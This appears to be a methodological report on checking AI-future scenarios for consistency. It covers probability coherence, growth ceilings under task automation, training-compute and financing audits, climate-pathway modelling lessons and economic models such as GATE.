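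They measure a conflict by the profit that someone betting against the forecaster could guarantee. For example, if a forecaster gives both main US parties a 60% chance of winning the presidency, betting against both makes money whoever wins. A set of answers fails if the conflict is at least as bad as giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%.

On questions from prediction sites, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, broke the joint bounds in 24% of cases, the implication rule in 27% and the weighted average in 47%. Newer models may do better, but the pattern suggests that a team with time for only one check should choose the weighted average. That check also exposed an inconsistency in the panel's treaty forecasts, which had satisfied the joint bounds.

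Models whose probabilities conflicted less generally forecast more accurately. The link was strongest for the check that the chance of one event, multiplied by the chance of a second given the first, equals the chance of both. Conflict on this check had a correlation with forecasting error of 0.92 on the prediction-site questions and 0.71 on questions from news articles. On the weighted-average check, the same measure of conflict had correlations of only 0.20 and −0.11, so passing that check is weak evidence of accuracy. The sample of models was also small, and Paleka and colleagues accept that better models may simply be better at both avoiding conflicts and forecasting.

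They also tried to repair forecasts automatically by replacing a model's answers with the coherent set of probabilities that a bettor would use to bet against it. The repaired forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the repair, but not reliably more accurate. A forecaster who knows nothing can pass several of the checks by answering 50% to every question. Software is therefore a good way for a scenario team to find conflicts among its probabilities, but a poor way to decide how to resolve them.

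### Why a detailed story seems more likely

The joint probability of several events can't exceed the probability of any one of them. People break this rule more naturally than any other rule of probability, because a story that explains how an event happens often seems more likely than the event alone.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used the term "conjunction fallacy" for judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Their 1983 paper *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Most respondents thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Some critics reply that people take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, which would make the answer reasonable.

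That reply doesn't work for another of their experiments, which is closer to scenario writing. They asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended, both in that year. The second group gave higher estimates, even though an invasion was only one of several events that could accompany a suspension. Neither group saw the other's question, so nobody could have inferred a contrast between the two. The invasion gave a reason for the suspension, and the forecasters seem to have judged how well the story held together.

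People are prone to the same mistake with storylines about AI. "A major AI accident in 2028 leads to binding limits by 2030" can't be more likely than "binding limits are in force in 2030", since the second also covers cases where governments agree without an accident. The first may still seem more likely because the accident explains why governments would agree. A panel should therefore estimate the chance of limits before reading the story, or one group should estimate that chance and another the chance of the full scenario.

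The rule also applies to published probabilities, such as the appliedAI Institute's 45% for Accelerated Pace. If that figure covers only the speed of progress, the full scenario must be less likely, because it also includes an institutional crisis and falling revenue from labour, unless those consequences are certain to follow. If the figure covers the full scenario, each of those consequences must have a probability of at least 45%, so a reader who gives the fall in revenue a 30% chance can't accept it.

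## Testing a capability path against growth, investment and computing power

A panel can give mutually consistent probabilities and still assign weight to a scenario that simple arithmetic would rule out. Fast economic growth needs a source of extra output, and ever larger training runs need chips, electricity and money. An analyst can check much of this in a spreadsheet, without a full simulation model.

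### How much output automation can add

Suppose AI automates half of the work people do now, and the economy grows by 20% a year for ten years, multiplying output by 6.2. Whether automating half the work could produce that growth depends on how well more of one task makes up for less of another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, s. When s is below 1, tasks substitute poorly, as in a hospital that has unlimited diagnoses but still needs nurses.

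In the standard model, tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, y(i) is the amount of task i that gets done, and total output is:

Y = [∫ y(i)^((s−1)/s) di]^(s/(s−1))

If each worker produces one unit of any task and a workforce of L is spread evenly, every y(i) equals L, and so does output. Now let AI do an unlimited amount of a share b of the tasks. Because s is below 1, the inner exponent is negative, so the terms for those tasks shrink to zero. They no longer hold output back, but they can't raise it any further either. The workers move to the remaining tasks, each of which now gets L/(1−b). Output becomes:

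Y = [(1−b) × (L/(1−b))^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1)) = L × (1−b)^(−1/(1−s))

With s and b both at 0.5, the ceiling is four times the original output. Output doubles because half the tasks no longer limit it, and doubles again because each remaining task has twice as many workers. A fourfold rise over ten years is about 15% a year, so the scenario with 20% growth exceeds the ceiling and one with 2% growth stays well below it.

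The result is sensitive to both numbers. The table shows the ceiling as a multiple of original output, with the equivalent annual growth over ten years in brackets.

| Share of tasks automated | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.5 (4%) | 1.8 (6%) | 2.6 (10%) |
| 50% | 2.7 (10%) | 4.0 (15%) | 10.1 (26%) |
| 80% | 10.0 (26%) | 25.0 (38%) | 214 (71%) |

With half the tasks automated, 20% growth passes if s is above about 0.62. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses 0.3 for s. Most published estimates measure how easily capital replaces labour, and the ones Jones and Tonetti cite range from 0.3 to 0.7. They treat these as upper limits on s because the estimates also include firms switching tasks from workers to machines. They also point out that computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% although computing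 power grew enormously, as a low elasticity predicts. A value of 0.5 is therefore fairly favourable to fast growth, and a scenario that assumes 0.7 needs a justification for it.

The share of tasks is harder to estimate, because nobody has a list of all tasks with their proper weights. Jones and Tonetti prefer the share of costs. They take a third of GDP as the cost of cognitive work that AI might do, and ask what would happen if that work became unlimited and nothing else changed. Output would rise by just under a fifth with s at 0.3 and by half with s at 0.5, and would more than triple with s at 0.75. Their formula, (1−b)^(−s/(1−s)), has a smaller exponent because the displaced workers don't move to other tasks. A checker has to know whether a scenario assumes that they do. If half the workforce loses its jobs and stays unemployed, output can at most double with s at 0.5, whereas it could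 quadruple if those workers moved to other tasks.

### What the ceiling leaves out

No AI system can do an unlimited amount of work, so actual output would be below the ceiling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies the same kind of model to AI research and gives a formula for a limited supply of AI labour. With s and b at 0.5, output doubles when AI labour equals the human workforce and reaches 3.6 times its original level when AI labour is ten times the workforce. Most of the possible gain therefore arrives well before AI labour becomes unlimited.

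Other omissions could raise the ceiling:

- **Capital accumulation.** A richer economy can invest in more machines. This adds nothing to tasks where AI is already unlimited, but it can give workers better equipment for the rest. As wages rise, it also becomes worthwhile to automate more tasks, so b increases. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines also improve with the data they accumulate, and if tasks substitute poorly for each other, automation keeps spreading.
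- **New tasks.** An entirely new product could add to output. But Jones and Tonetti note that when every task is essential, a new one may be just another bottleneck. They model inventions as better ways to do old tasks, such as tilling soil with a tractor instead of an ox.
- **Faster research.** Better technology can make people more productive at the tasks they keep. In the example, 20% annual growth would pass if output per worker on those tasks also rose by about 4.5% a year. Jones and Tonetti assume 0.5%, so a scenario writer who relies on this route has to explain a ninefold increase.

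The ceiling limits how much output can rise in total, not how fast, so an exclusion rule based on it has to state the number of years as well as s and b. For example, growth of 20% a year for five years multiplies output by only about 2.5, which half the tasks could support.

### The dispute over explosive growth

Economists who expect modest growth and those who think growth could explode often use the same model. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes their disagreement largely to how seriously they take "weak links", the slow tasks that limit everything else. As b approaches 1, the ceiling rises without limit, so whether growth is modest or explosive depends on how fast the remaining human tasks disappear.

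Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. People's share therefore fell from 67% to 19%, halving about every 40 years. When s is 0.5, each halving quadruples the ceiling. Sustained growth of 20% a year would then require a halving every 7.6 years, more than five times the historical pace.

Their simulations also automate the production of ideas, so progress speeds up further progress. If machines keep improving at the rate seen across private business, annual growth rises slowly and reaches only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be if growth had stayed constant. If the whole economy improves like the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. An infinite income is a sign that the model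 has broken down rather than a forecast, but the simulation does show that weak links alone don't rule out very fast growth.

The historical estimates are also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved than workers drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. They describe the paper as preliminary.

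Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth can't speed up until the vast majority of weak links are gone, which delays the largest gains. He adds that weak links may make the dangers arrive sooner, because damage to one essential system, such as finance, can be very costly. The UK's Open Frontier scenario pairs slow growth with severe harm from AI, so that pairing alone doesn't make it contradictory.

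Some estimates are far lower than any ceiling. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and by less than 0.53% once he allows for tasks that are hard to learn. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much. These estimates are predictions of how much work AI will automate and how much money that will save. They can make a high-growth scenario look improbable, but they can't show that it is inconsistent, because the scenario may assume much more automation.

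Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, make the case for explosive growth. In their model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result if automation spreads fast enough. Jones and Tonetti doubt that it will, so the two papers disagree mainly about how fast automation spreads.

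Tadepalli's results show how uncertain that speed is, even within AI research. He asks whether software progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of researchers and chips. This requires each doubling of the total research done so far to more than double both the labour that AI supplies and the ceiling set by the tasks only humans can do. His central estimates are 1.07 doublings for AI labour and 3.45 for the ceiling, but both ranges extend below one. Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of his simulations. The result depends most on how quickly the computing power AI needs for the same work falls, and existing estimates of that rate differ tenfold.

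His model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) says that limited computing power and data may slow software progress. A million automated researchers are also useful only if they can divide up the work, and Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that standard growth models assume they always can. It still concludes that an explosion is probable, but that the usual evidence for one is weaker than it appears.

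Even explosive growth in software research wouldn't immediately cause explosive growth in GDP, because the rest of the economy would still depend on tasks done by people. A scenario set can reasonably include both fast and slow growth after a capability take-off. But a scenario that combines 20% growth with AI doing only a quarter of the work needs to include another source of output.

The UK set passes this check because its growth claims are modest. In Augmented Growth, the economy could expand by up to a third over the 2030s, or 2.9% a year. In Take-Off, growth matches the post-war boom. The specific growth rates are harder to explain. In Transformation Economy, unemployment reduces consumer spending and profits go overseas, which almost cancels the gains from AI. In Take-Off, unemployment is higher still and a US partnership controls the best systems, but luxury spending and an investment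 boom keep growth high. If that growth is meant to be British, the scenario needs a reason why the profits now stay in the country.

### Auditing a training path

A similar calculation tests whether training runs could grow as fast as a scenario assumes. CFG starts from 4.6 × 10^26 operations in 2024 and gives each scenario a growth factor, which it reduces every year because of limits on power, chips, data and communication between chips. In Take-off, the factor starts at 3.5 and is multiplied by 0.9 each year. If the reduction begins in 2026, the factors for 2025 to 2030 are 3.5, 3.15, 2.84, 2.55, 2.30 and 2.07. Their product is 378, so the largest run of 2030 uses about 1.7 × 10^29 operations, which is above the upper bound of 10^29 that CFG cites from Epoch AI for that year.

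CFG's text leaves several parts of the calculation unspecified, so this apparent contradiction may not be a real one. The text doesn't give a start date for the reduction. If the reduction applies from 2025, the 2030 run is 9.3 × 10^28, just below the bound. The starting run is Grok 3, which CFG counts as a 2024 model although xAI released it in February 2025. Counting it as a 2025 model removes a year of growth and gives 8.4 × 10^28.

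It is also unclear whether the 0.9 multiplies the whole factor, so that 3.5 becomes 3.15, or only the growth above 1, so that 250% growth becomes 225% and the factor becomes 3.25. The table shows both versions, with the reduction starting in 2026 and without the special events that CFG adds to some scenarios.

| Scenario | First factor | Yearly reduction | 2030 run if the whole factor shrinks | 2030 run if only growth above 1 shrinks |
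|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 2.5 | 0.7 | 5.3 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^28 |
| Big AI | 3 | 0.8 | 1.2 × 10^28 | 5.0 × 10^28 |
| Diplomacy | 3.25 | 0.85 | 4.7 × 10^28 | 1.2 × 10^29 |
| Arms Race | 3.25 | 0.875 | 7.3 × 10^28 | 1.5 × 10^29 |
| Take-off | 3.5 | 0.9 | 1.7 × 10^29 | 2.9 × 10^29 |

The choice matters most for Plateau, where the two results differ 20-fold. If the whole growth factor shrinks, it falls below 1 in 2028, and each year's largest training run is smaller than the previous year's from then on. That fits the ending in which developers stop training large new models in 2028. CFG also publishes a table of annual growth rates, and a reviewer should use it to determine which method is right before reporting a fault.

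Even 1.7 × 10^29 wouldn't rule out Take-off, because Epoch's figure is an estimate rather than a physical limit, and the excess equals only about nine months of growth at the rate assumed for 2030. The bound covers only training runs that start from scratch, so continued training of an earlier model could exceed it. CFG also notes that a large public-private project could have more computing power than any one company. Either could explain the excess in the scenario, but the text should make clear which one does.

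CFG's second upper bound, from the AI 2027 project, is looser. The project forecasts that the leading company's computing power will grow 3.4-fold a year. If training runs grew at that rate until 2030, the largest would use 7.1 × 10^29 operations, seven times Epoch's figure. The same scenario can therefore pass or fail depending on which source the checker picks.

A capability path that fails a compute audit may still be possible, because better algorithms can raise capability without larger training runs. The failure shows only that the training path needs to be revised.

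The same arithmetic can catch mistakes in a set's evidence. The Government Office for Science reports that the performance of leading chip clusters doubles every 10 months and that, on this trend, clusters in 2028 could be up to 20 times as powerful as today's. But only three doublings fit between the report's publication in June 2026 and the end of 2028, which gives an eightfold increase. A 20-fold increase would take until early 2030. The estimate may come from an older source and so start from an earlier date. A department that used the 20-fold figure to plan for 2028 would expect more than twice as much computing power as the trend supports.

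### Paying for training in a downturn

The cost of a training run is the amount of computing it uses multiplied by the price of computing. Suppose, for illustration, that the price falls by 30% a year. A developer with a flat budget could then make its largest run 43% bigger every year, because 1/0.7 is 1.43. If its budget fell by 20% a year, the run could still grow by 14%. A downturn is therefore compatible with slowly growing runs, but not with runs that triple every year.

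CFG's Plateau fits this pattern if the whole growth factor shrinks. At the same falling price, spending on the largest run would rise by 75% in 2025 and 22% in 2026, then fall by 14% in 2027 and 40% in 2028. This roughly matches the scenario's last burst of building before the money runs out. The other ending, Decentralised Mayhem, is harder to finance. Training grows faster than the trend in 2029, as developers urgently build closed models to defend against AI-driven cyberattacks. The attacks give them a reason to build the models, but somebody would also have to pay for them, such as governments or large companies with other income.

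In Take-off, by contrast, the 2030 run would cost about four times as much as the 2027 run. The Government Office for Science expects the largest runs to cost over a billion dollars by 2027, so the 2030 run would cost at least four billion. Large technology companies could probably afford that. But the data centres, failed experiments, staff and computing power to serve customers cost far more than the final run, so almost any scenario will look affordable if the budget covers only that run.

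The source of investment matters as much as the total. The office reports that outside funding for AI companies grew by 40% in 2024 and more than tripled in 2025. Capital spending by major listed technology companies also rose by more than 70% in a year, but these companies often pay for it out of retained earnings. They can therefore keep building for a while after investors lose interest, unlike a developer that depends on outside funding.

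In an invented example, a developer has revenue of 40, costs of 100 and outside funding of 60. If the funding falls to 20, revenue has to double to 80 or the developer must cut costs. The office says that revenue at leading developers has been growing several-fold each year, so doubling it isn't absurd. But sales usually weaken in a downturn, and a scenario is inconsistent if customers are disappointed with AI yet their payments replace the missing investment.

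The UK's Slow Burn avoids this problem. A market correction in 2028 ruins many start-ups, though large companies survive, and capability progress slows after that year, so the scenario doesn't require a huge training budget when money is short. An editor who kept the correction but replaced the slow trajectory with continued progress would have to explain who pays for it.

In Open Frontier, a correction also hits developers in 2028, conflict limits the supply of chips, and competition keeps prices low. Even so, many companies and countries compete near the frontier, often with open-weight models. Catching up is cheaper than it would be in a boom because the frontier is moving slowly. China could also subsidise its developers to gain influence abroad, as its AI exports do in the scenario. The pairing is possible, but only if somebody accepts low profits for several years.

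Electricity needs its own check, because money can't always buy a grid connection in time. The average power for a training run is the number of operations divided by both the operations per joule and the length of the run in seconds. If chips perform 2 × 10^12 useful operations per joule, including cooling and other losses, a 100-day run of 1.7 × 10^29 operations needs about 10 gigawatts, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. The efficiency figure is an assumption, and doubling either it or the length of the run would halve the power. Scenario writers who include such a run should say where the electricity would come from and whether the power stations and lines could be ready by 2030.

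Training and customer use also compete for chips and electricity. In Augmented Growth, demand for AI exceeds what the grid and data centres can supply, which limits how far firms can automate. The office gives this as one reason people keep their jobs in that scenario. It also acknowledges that the computing power and energy needed for widespread use could be a significant constraint in many futures, and recommends more modelling. If a team makes chips plentiful in Augmented Growth, it also has to reconsider the employment outcome.

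### High capability with low adoption

The UK set generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more use, but its evidence suggests that the two can grow at very different rates. METR's measure of software task length rose 180-fold, from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. UK sources show that over a slightly longer period, the share of firms using AI a little more than doubled, to around one in four, and that fewer than a third of employees in those firms use it.

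The comparison is limited because a share of firms can't rise 180-fold, and longer software tasks may matter little to a restaurant or a builder. Consumers have also taken up AI much faster than firms. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025, and the number had been doubling every seven months. A single adoption score hides this difference, so the pairing is easier to test with separate scores for households and firms.

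The evidence does help with the top of the adoption scale, where a score means that AI is embedded throughout businesses. For nearly every firm to use AI by the end of 2030, the share of firms using it would have to grow by about 36% a year, which is close to its recent pace. But nearly every employee would have to use it too, and the share of employees who do would have to more than triple in four and a half years. Transformation Economy, which has the top score, therefore depends less on new firms trying AI than on existing users handing much more work to it.

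The share b in the growth formula should be the share of work that firms actually hand over to AI, not the share AI could do in a test. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) assumes that AI could eventually do 60% of tasks, but that the costs of checking, liability and integration limit the share it takes over to 48%. With s at 0.5, the formula allows just over 20% growth a year for ten years if AI does 60% of tasks, but only 14% if it does 48%. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* goes further and treats the cost of human checking, rather than the cost of automation, as the bottleneck to growth.

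Low adoption is harder to sustain if AI becomes much cheaper than people. The Government Office for Science assumes in its high-adoption scenarios that firms using AI outcompete slower ones, and that some accept legal risks to get ahead. Habit and caution might delay adoption for a few years, but hesitant firms would eventually lose business to competitors that use AI. A law, a shortage of chips or restricted access to the best models would limit adoption for longer because it holds back every competitor. A rule excluding scenarios that pair high capability with low adoption would therefore need to specify how long the pairing lasts and which barriers are absent.

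Pairing very capable AI with today's level of adoption limits economic growth. If a quarter of firms use AI, a third of their employees use it, and firms are all the same size, about 8% of workers use AI. Even if AI did everything those workers do, output would rise by at most 19% with s at 0.5, or less than 2% a year over ten years. A scenario that adds rapid growth to this pairing needs some other source of output. The most plausible one is research, since a few laboratories could use AI to discover a better battery or drug that millions of people then buy without using AI themselves.

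## Testing pairings with simulation models

The calculations so far took investment as given and estimated how much growth or training it could support. But growth also funds investment, and a simulation model can calculate both together, year by year. Climate researchers have done the most to test pairings with such models, so their results are a good guide to what the method can do for AI.

### Crossing five worlds with levels of warming

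*The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways and their Energy, Land Use, and Greenhouse Gas Emissions Implications* (Riahi, van Vuuren and colleagues, 2016) describes a matrix whose columns are five possible worlds. SSP1 is a sustainable world, SSP2 continues past trends, SSP4 is highly unequal, and SSP5 has fast economic growth powered by fossil fuels. SSP3 is a fragmented world in which nationalism revives, economies grow slowly and the population reaches 12.6 billion by 2100.

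The rows are levels of radiative forcing in 2100. Radiative forcing is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other pollutants trap, measured in watts per square metre. The levels are 2.6, 3.4, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5, and the lowest roughly matches the goal of limiting warming to 2°C.

The pathways contain no new climate policies. Modellers first ran each pathway as it was, then added policies to lower forcing to each target. For this they needed a third element, the shared policy assumptions, which describe how governments cooperate on climate in each pathway. In SSP1 and SSP4, all regions cooperate from 2020. In SSP2 and SSP5, they move to global cooperation between 2020 and 2040. In SSP3, richer regions join between 2020 and 2040 and poorer ones between 2030 and 2050, and their policies barely cover emissions from land use.

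Six teams then ran the pathways through their own integrated assessment models, which link the economy to energy, land use and emissions. They produced 24 scenarios without new policies and 81 with them.

### The cells that stayed empty

Five of the six teams modelled SSP3, and none could reach the 2.6 W/m² target from it. That target requires low-carbon sources to supply about 60% of the world's energy by 2050, up from 17% in 2010. In most SSP3 runs without new policies, the low-carbon share falls instead. Many countries also join the effort to cut emissions late, and energy crops compete with food crops for a large, poor population.

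The next target, 3.4, was achievable, so a rule against pairing a fragmented world with ambitious climate policy would be too broad. The rule would have to specify the target, just as a rule about AI treaties has to specify the ceiling on training runs.

SSP5 is a less clear case. Of the four teams that modelled it, only the one using WITCH-GLOBIOM failed to reach 2.6. SSP5 was also the only pathway to reach 8.5. Riahi and colleagues suggest that a version of SSP3 with faster economic growth might also reach 8.5, and that it would be useful to researchers because it would combine severe climate change with a population poorly able to cope. Planners may therefore need to consider a pairing that no model produced.

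The policy assumptions also helped to produce the main failure. Riahi and colleagues chose them mainly to reinforce how hard it is to cut emissions in each world. The SSP3 result therefore applies only to a fragmented world with late and patchy climate policy. A fragmented world with an early agreement might still meet the target, but the models can't be used to test whether such a world could reach that agreement. An AI team that copied this design should run each column with several policy assumptions to tell whether the world or the policy caused a failure.

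### Why a failed run is not proof

A model may fail because it includes too few ways to cut emissions, because it limits how quickly new technologies can spread, or because prices rise so high that its equations no longer have a solution. None of these failures proves that the required change is impossible in the real world. Riahi and colleagues treat the SSP3 failures as a sign of greater risk that the change is technically or economically out of reach. They also warn that politics can block a path that a model solves easily.

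Five failures are stronger evidence than one, but they aren't fully independent. All the teams used the same population and economic projections for each pathway, so a mistake in those would affect every model.

Summaries can also omit failed runs. For SSP5 at 2.6, the average carbon price over the century ranges from about $21 to $44 a tonne, but that range covers only the three models that produced a solution and excludes the one for which the target was hardest to meet. Reports on AI pairings should therefore give the number of failed runs next to the range.

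### GATE: from investment to automation and back

Epoch AI's GATE is an integrated assessment model of AI and the world economy. *GATE* (2025) describes the model as a loop that starts with investment. Each year, an imaginary planner divides world output among consumption, computer hardware, hardware research, software research and other capital. The planner chooses the split that gives a typical household the most valuable stream of consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance how AI will develop.

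Spending on hardware adds to the world's stock of chips, which loses 30% of its capacity a year. Expanding the stock quickly costs disproportionately more, because chip factories take about two years to build. Hardware research improves only new chips, whereas software research makes every existing chip more useful. The stock of chips multiplied by software efficiency is "effective compute", which the planner divides between training AI systems and running them.

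Effective compute then determines the share of tasks that AI can do. GATE assumes that this share rises steadily with each tenfold increase in computing power:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (1 − log₁₀(T/C)/G)

Here f₀ is the share already automated, T is the training needed to automate everything, and C is the size of the largest training run, adjusted upwards because a model can do harder tasks if it runs for longer. G is the number of tenfold increases in training between the point where automation starts to rise and T. For example, if f₀ is 5%, G is 5 and C is a hundredth of T, AI can do 62% of tasks.

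In GATE, AI systems count as additional workers on the tasks they can do. The default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.61, which is within the range used earlier for the automation ceiling. If AI did unlimited work on half the tasks, total labour input would rise 5.8-fold. Output would rise only 3.1-fold at first, because the stock of buildings and machines would not have grown yet.

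Higher output then pays for more capital, chips and research, and the loop starts again. In a review for Epoch AI, Golub highlights that this differs from ordinary growth because labour becomes something an economy can build up, like machinery.

### Results that would rule out the real 2025

GATE's default settings produce very fast growth. *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* reports that the world economy grows 23% in 2027 under these settings, a result that startled the discussion's two presenters. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* reports that more than a fifth of yearly output could be reinvested in AI, even when the planner is unsure how much AI can automate.

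Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year and full automation would let AI capture much of that value. But GATE's estimate of actual spending on computing at the start of the simulation is $200 billion a year, 125 times less. Ruling out scenarios that depart from the planner's path would therefore rule out what actually happened in 2025.

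Epoch AI sees the gap as a sign that the world could be investing far too little. The gap may also mean that the model is wrong about costs or benefits, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it still has to calibrate GATE with real-world data. For now, GATE is better at showing how an assumption affects the results than at predicting spending or growth in a given year.

The GATE paper lists many other limitations. The model leaves out competition between companies, shortages of training data and explicit limits on electricity, which probably makes its AI progress too fast. It also leaves out technological progress outside AI, which may make its growth too slow.

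### The pairings GATE would exclude

GATE would probably rule out pairing fast capability growth with shrinking investment, because its planner sees the returns from automation and keeps funding it. The pairing might still be possible if an early burst of spending had already bought enough hardware. Real investors could also cut spending because they ran short of cash or lost confidence, neither of which can happen to the planner.

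High capability with low adoption fails for a similar reason. The planner uses AI for any task where the benefits exceed the costs, unconstrained by cautious managers or liability laws. The paper mentions that a later version might include rules that protect the work of lawyers and judges.

GATE also excludes by assumption one of the most discussed AI futures, an investment boom that ends in a permanent plateau. Users can make the planner uncertain about whether automation will stall, but automation eventually reaches 100% in every simulation. The planner can therefore invest too little out of caution, but it can't invest heavily in full automation that never arrives.

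In GATE, users choose whether displaced workers move immediately to other tasks or never work again, so employment is an assumption rather than a result. The model also doesn't calculate wages, so it can't test a scenario's claims about pay or payroll taxes.

### Wages and the hardest tasks

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) focuses on wages. It treats work as a collection of tasks that differ in complexity, with technology automating ever more complex ones. In this model, wages depend largely on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be.

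An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that in two scenarios, the most complex task AI can do doubles in complexity every year. In the first, the share of tasks more than x times as complex as the easiest is x^(−0.1), so people's share of tasks halves every ten years but never reaches zero. In the second, no task is more than 1,024 times as complex as the easiest, so AI can do every task after ten years.

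*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises the scenarios. The business-as-usual scenario has no upper limit on complexity, and growth is about 2% a year. The baseline and aggressive scenarios for artificial general intelligence have a limit, and automation is complete within 20 years and five years respectively.

If there are always enough very complex tasks, wages may rise forever. If task complexity has a limit and AI reaches it, wages collapse because machines can do all the work people do. Wages can also fall before then. Automation pushes workers into the remaining tasks, and unless the economy builds up capital quickly enough, there are too many workers for those tasks.

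The limit on complexity therefore rules out full automation with high wages in the bounded scenarios. A ministry's forecast of steady payroll tax revenue after full automation would fail this test. But the exclusion applies only to wages, since people could still live on returns from capital or government payments. It is also weaker if AI automates productivity growth, which Korinek and Suh find could raise returns to labour as well as capital. Resources in fixed supply, such as land, could make wages fall further.

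The unbounded scenario instead excludes AI progress that eventually leaves people with no work. Existing data can't easily settle which version is right, because the disagreement is about tasks AI can't do yet.

GATE's automation curve ends at a fixed amount of training, so it assumes a limit, as Korinek and Suh's bounded scenarios do. If both project full automation, GATE's result doesn't independently confirm theirs.

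### Governance stays outside the models

Korinek and Suh's scenarios differ in task complexity and the speed of progress, but not in government policy. *GATE* lets users cap training runs, tax hardware or subsidise research, but nothing that happens in the simulation changes those choices. The climate matrix has the same limitation. Its policy assumptions come from the storyline, and simulated warming doesn't damage the economy or push governments to act.

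AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) places its model in a line of work, including GATE, that predicts when AI will reach a given level from the computing power needed to train it. More recent models in this line also cover how automating AI research speeds up progress. A limited search in October 2026 found no sign that governance reacts to capability in this model or in any other that links AI to the economy, although a model with this reaction may exist. Cross-impact balances include the reaction, but only as a score without dates or quantities.

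When policy is a fixed input, the model can't be used to rule out a pairing of capability and governance on the grounds that governments would have behaved differently. The table shows how much the results change when governments react. It assumes that the largest training run grows by the same factor every year from the end of 2026, and that limits stop this growth once they are in force. The figures give the run's size at the end of 2030 as a multiple of its size in 2026.

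| Yearly growth | No limits | Limits from the end of 2028 | Limits one year after runs reach 9 times their 2026 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| 3-fold | 81 | 9 | 27 |
| 4-fold | 256 | 16 | 36 |

The two middle columns allow any growth rate with or without limits. In the last column, governments react, so only the rates faster than twofold lead to limits by the end of 2030. This rules out slow growth with binding limits and fast growth without them. The outcomes are also closer together, because faster growth leads to earlier limits.

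A fixed policy causes another problem in GATE because the planner in the basic version knows about it from the beginning. If a user enters a cap that starts in 2029, the planner can adjust spending years ahead. Real companies wouldn't know whether a treaty was coming. They might hold back in case it did, or rush to finish a large training run before it took effect.

Fixed inputs are still useful because they make policies easy to compare, which is why the Government Office for Science left UK policy out of its scenarios. There is also little data on how governments respond to very capable AI, so an equation for it would largely be a guess. But the office says that the future could move from one of its scenarios into another, and policy is one of the most likely causes of such a move. A reasonable compromise is to run the model with several simple reaction rules, such as the one in the table,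 and report which pairings remain consistent under all of them.

### Turning a storyline into model inputs

Entering even a simple policy into a model can change its meaning. In the running example, the treaty sets a binding limit on the computing power used in a training run, but GATE measures the largest run in effective compute, which includes software improvements. A fixed number for the treaty's limit would therefore also ban progress from better algorithms.

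The mistake can reverse a result. If the ceiling is 5 × 10^25 operations, GATE's default for the largest run at the start of 2025, running a model for longer can substitute for up to about 316 times more training, which brings the equivalent total to 1.6 × 10^28. If the ceiling applies only to physical computing power, as in the treaty's text, software can improve a further 10,000-fold, which brings the total to 1.6 × 10^32. Full automation that needs 10^30 operations is therefore possible under the treaty as written, but not as entered in the model. If it needs 10^36, an estimate by Davidson that the GATE paper cites, neither version allows it.

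The paper gives the limit on software improvement as 10,000-fold in a table but 100,000-fold in the text. Users should therefore record the values they entered, not just that they used the defaults.

The climate researchers didn't go straight from stories to numbers. They first wrote "input tables" that described each world's assumptions in words, with groups of five to ten experts from different fields discussing how to interpret them. An AI team could adapt this as follows:

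1. List every claim in the storyline, and mark whether the model takes it as an input, calculates it as a result or leaves it out.
2. Describe each input in words, and have two people turn the descriptions into numbers separately. If their numbers differ widely, the storyline is too vague to test.
3. Run the model with the inputs alone. If someone adjusts the model until its investment matches the story, the match is not evidence for the story.
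4. Compare the results with the storyline's claims. For each disagreement, change one input at a time to find what would remove it.
5. Record whether the cause is the storyline, something missing from the model or the translation, and keep the failed runs.
6. If possible, repeat the test with a model built on different assumptions.

The Plateau scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* shows how much can be lost in the first step. Besides the data shortage and loss of investors described earlier, the scenario includes synthetic data that is expensive and ineffective, and AI agents that lose track during long tasks.

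| Claim in Plateau | Closest input in GATE | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Good training data runs out | More training needed for full automation | GATE has no data, so the cause is missing |
| Agents fail at long tasks | The same input | GATE can't separate this from the data shortage |
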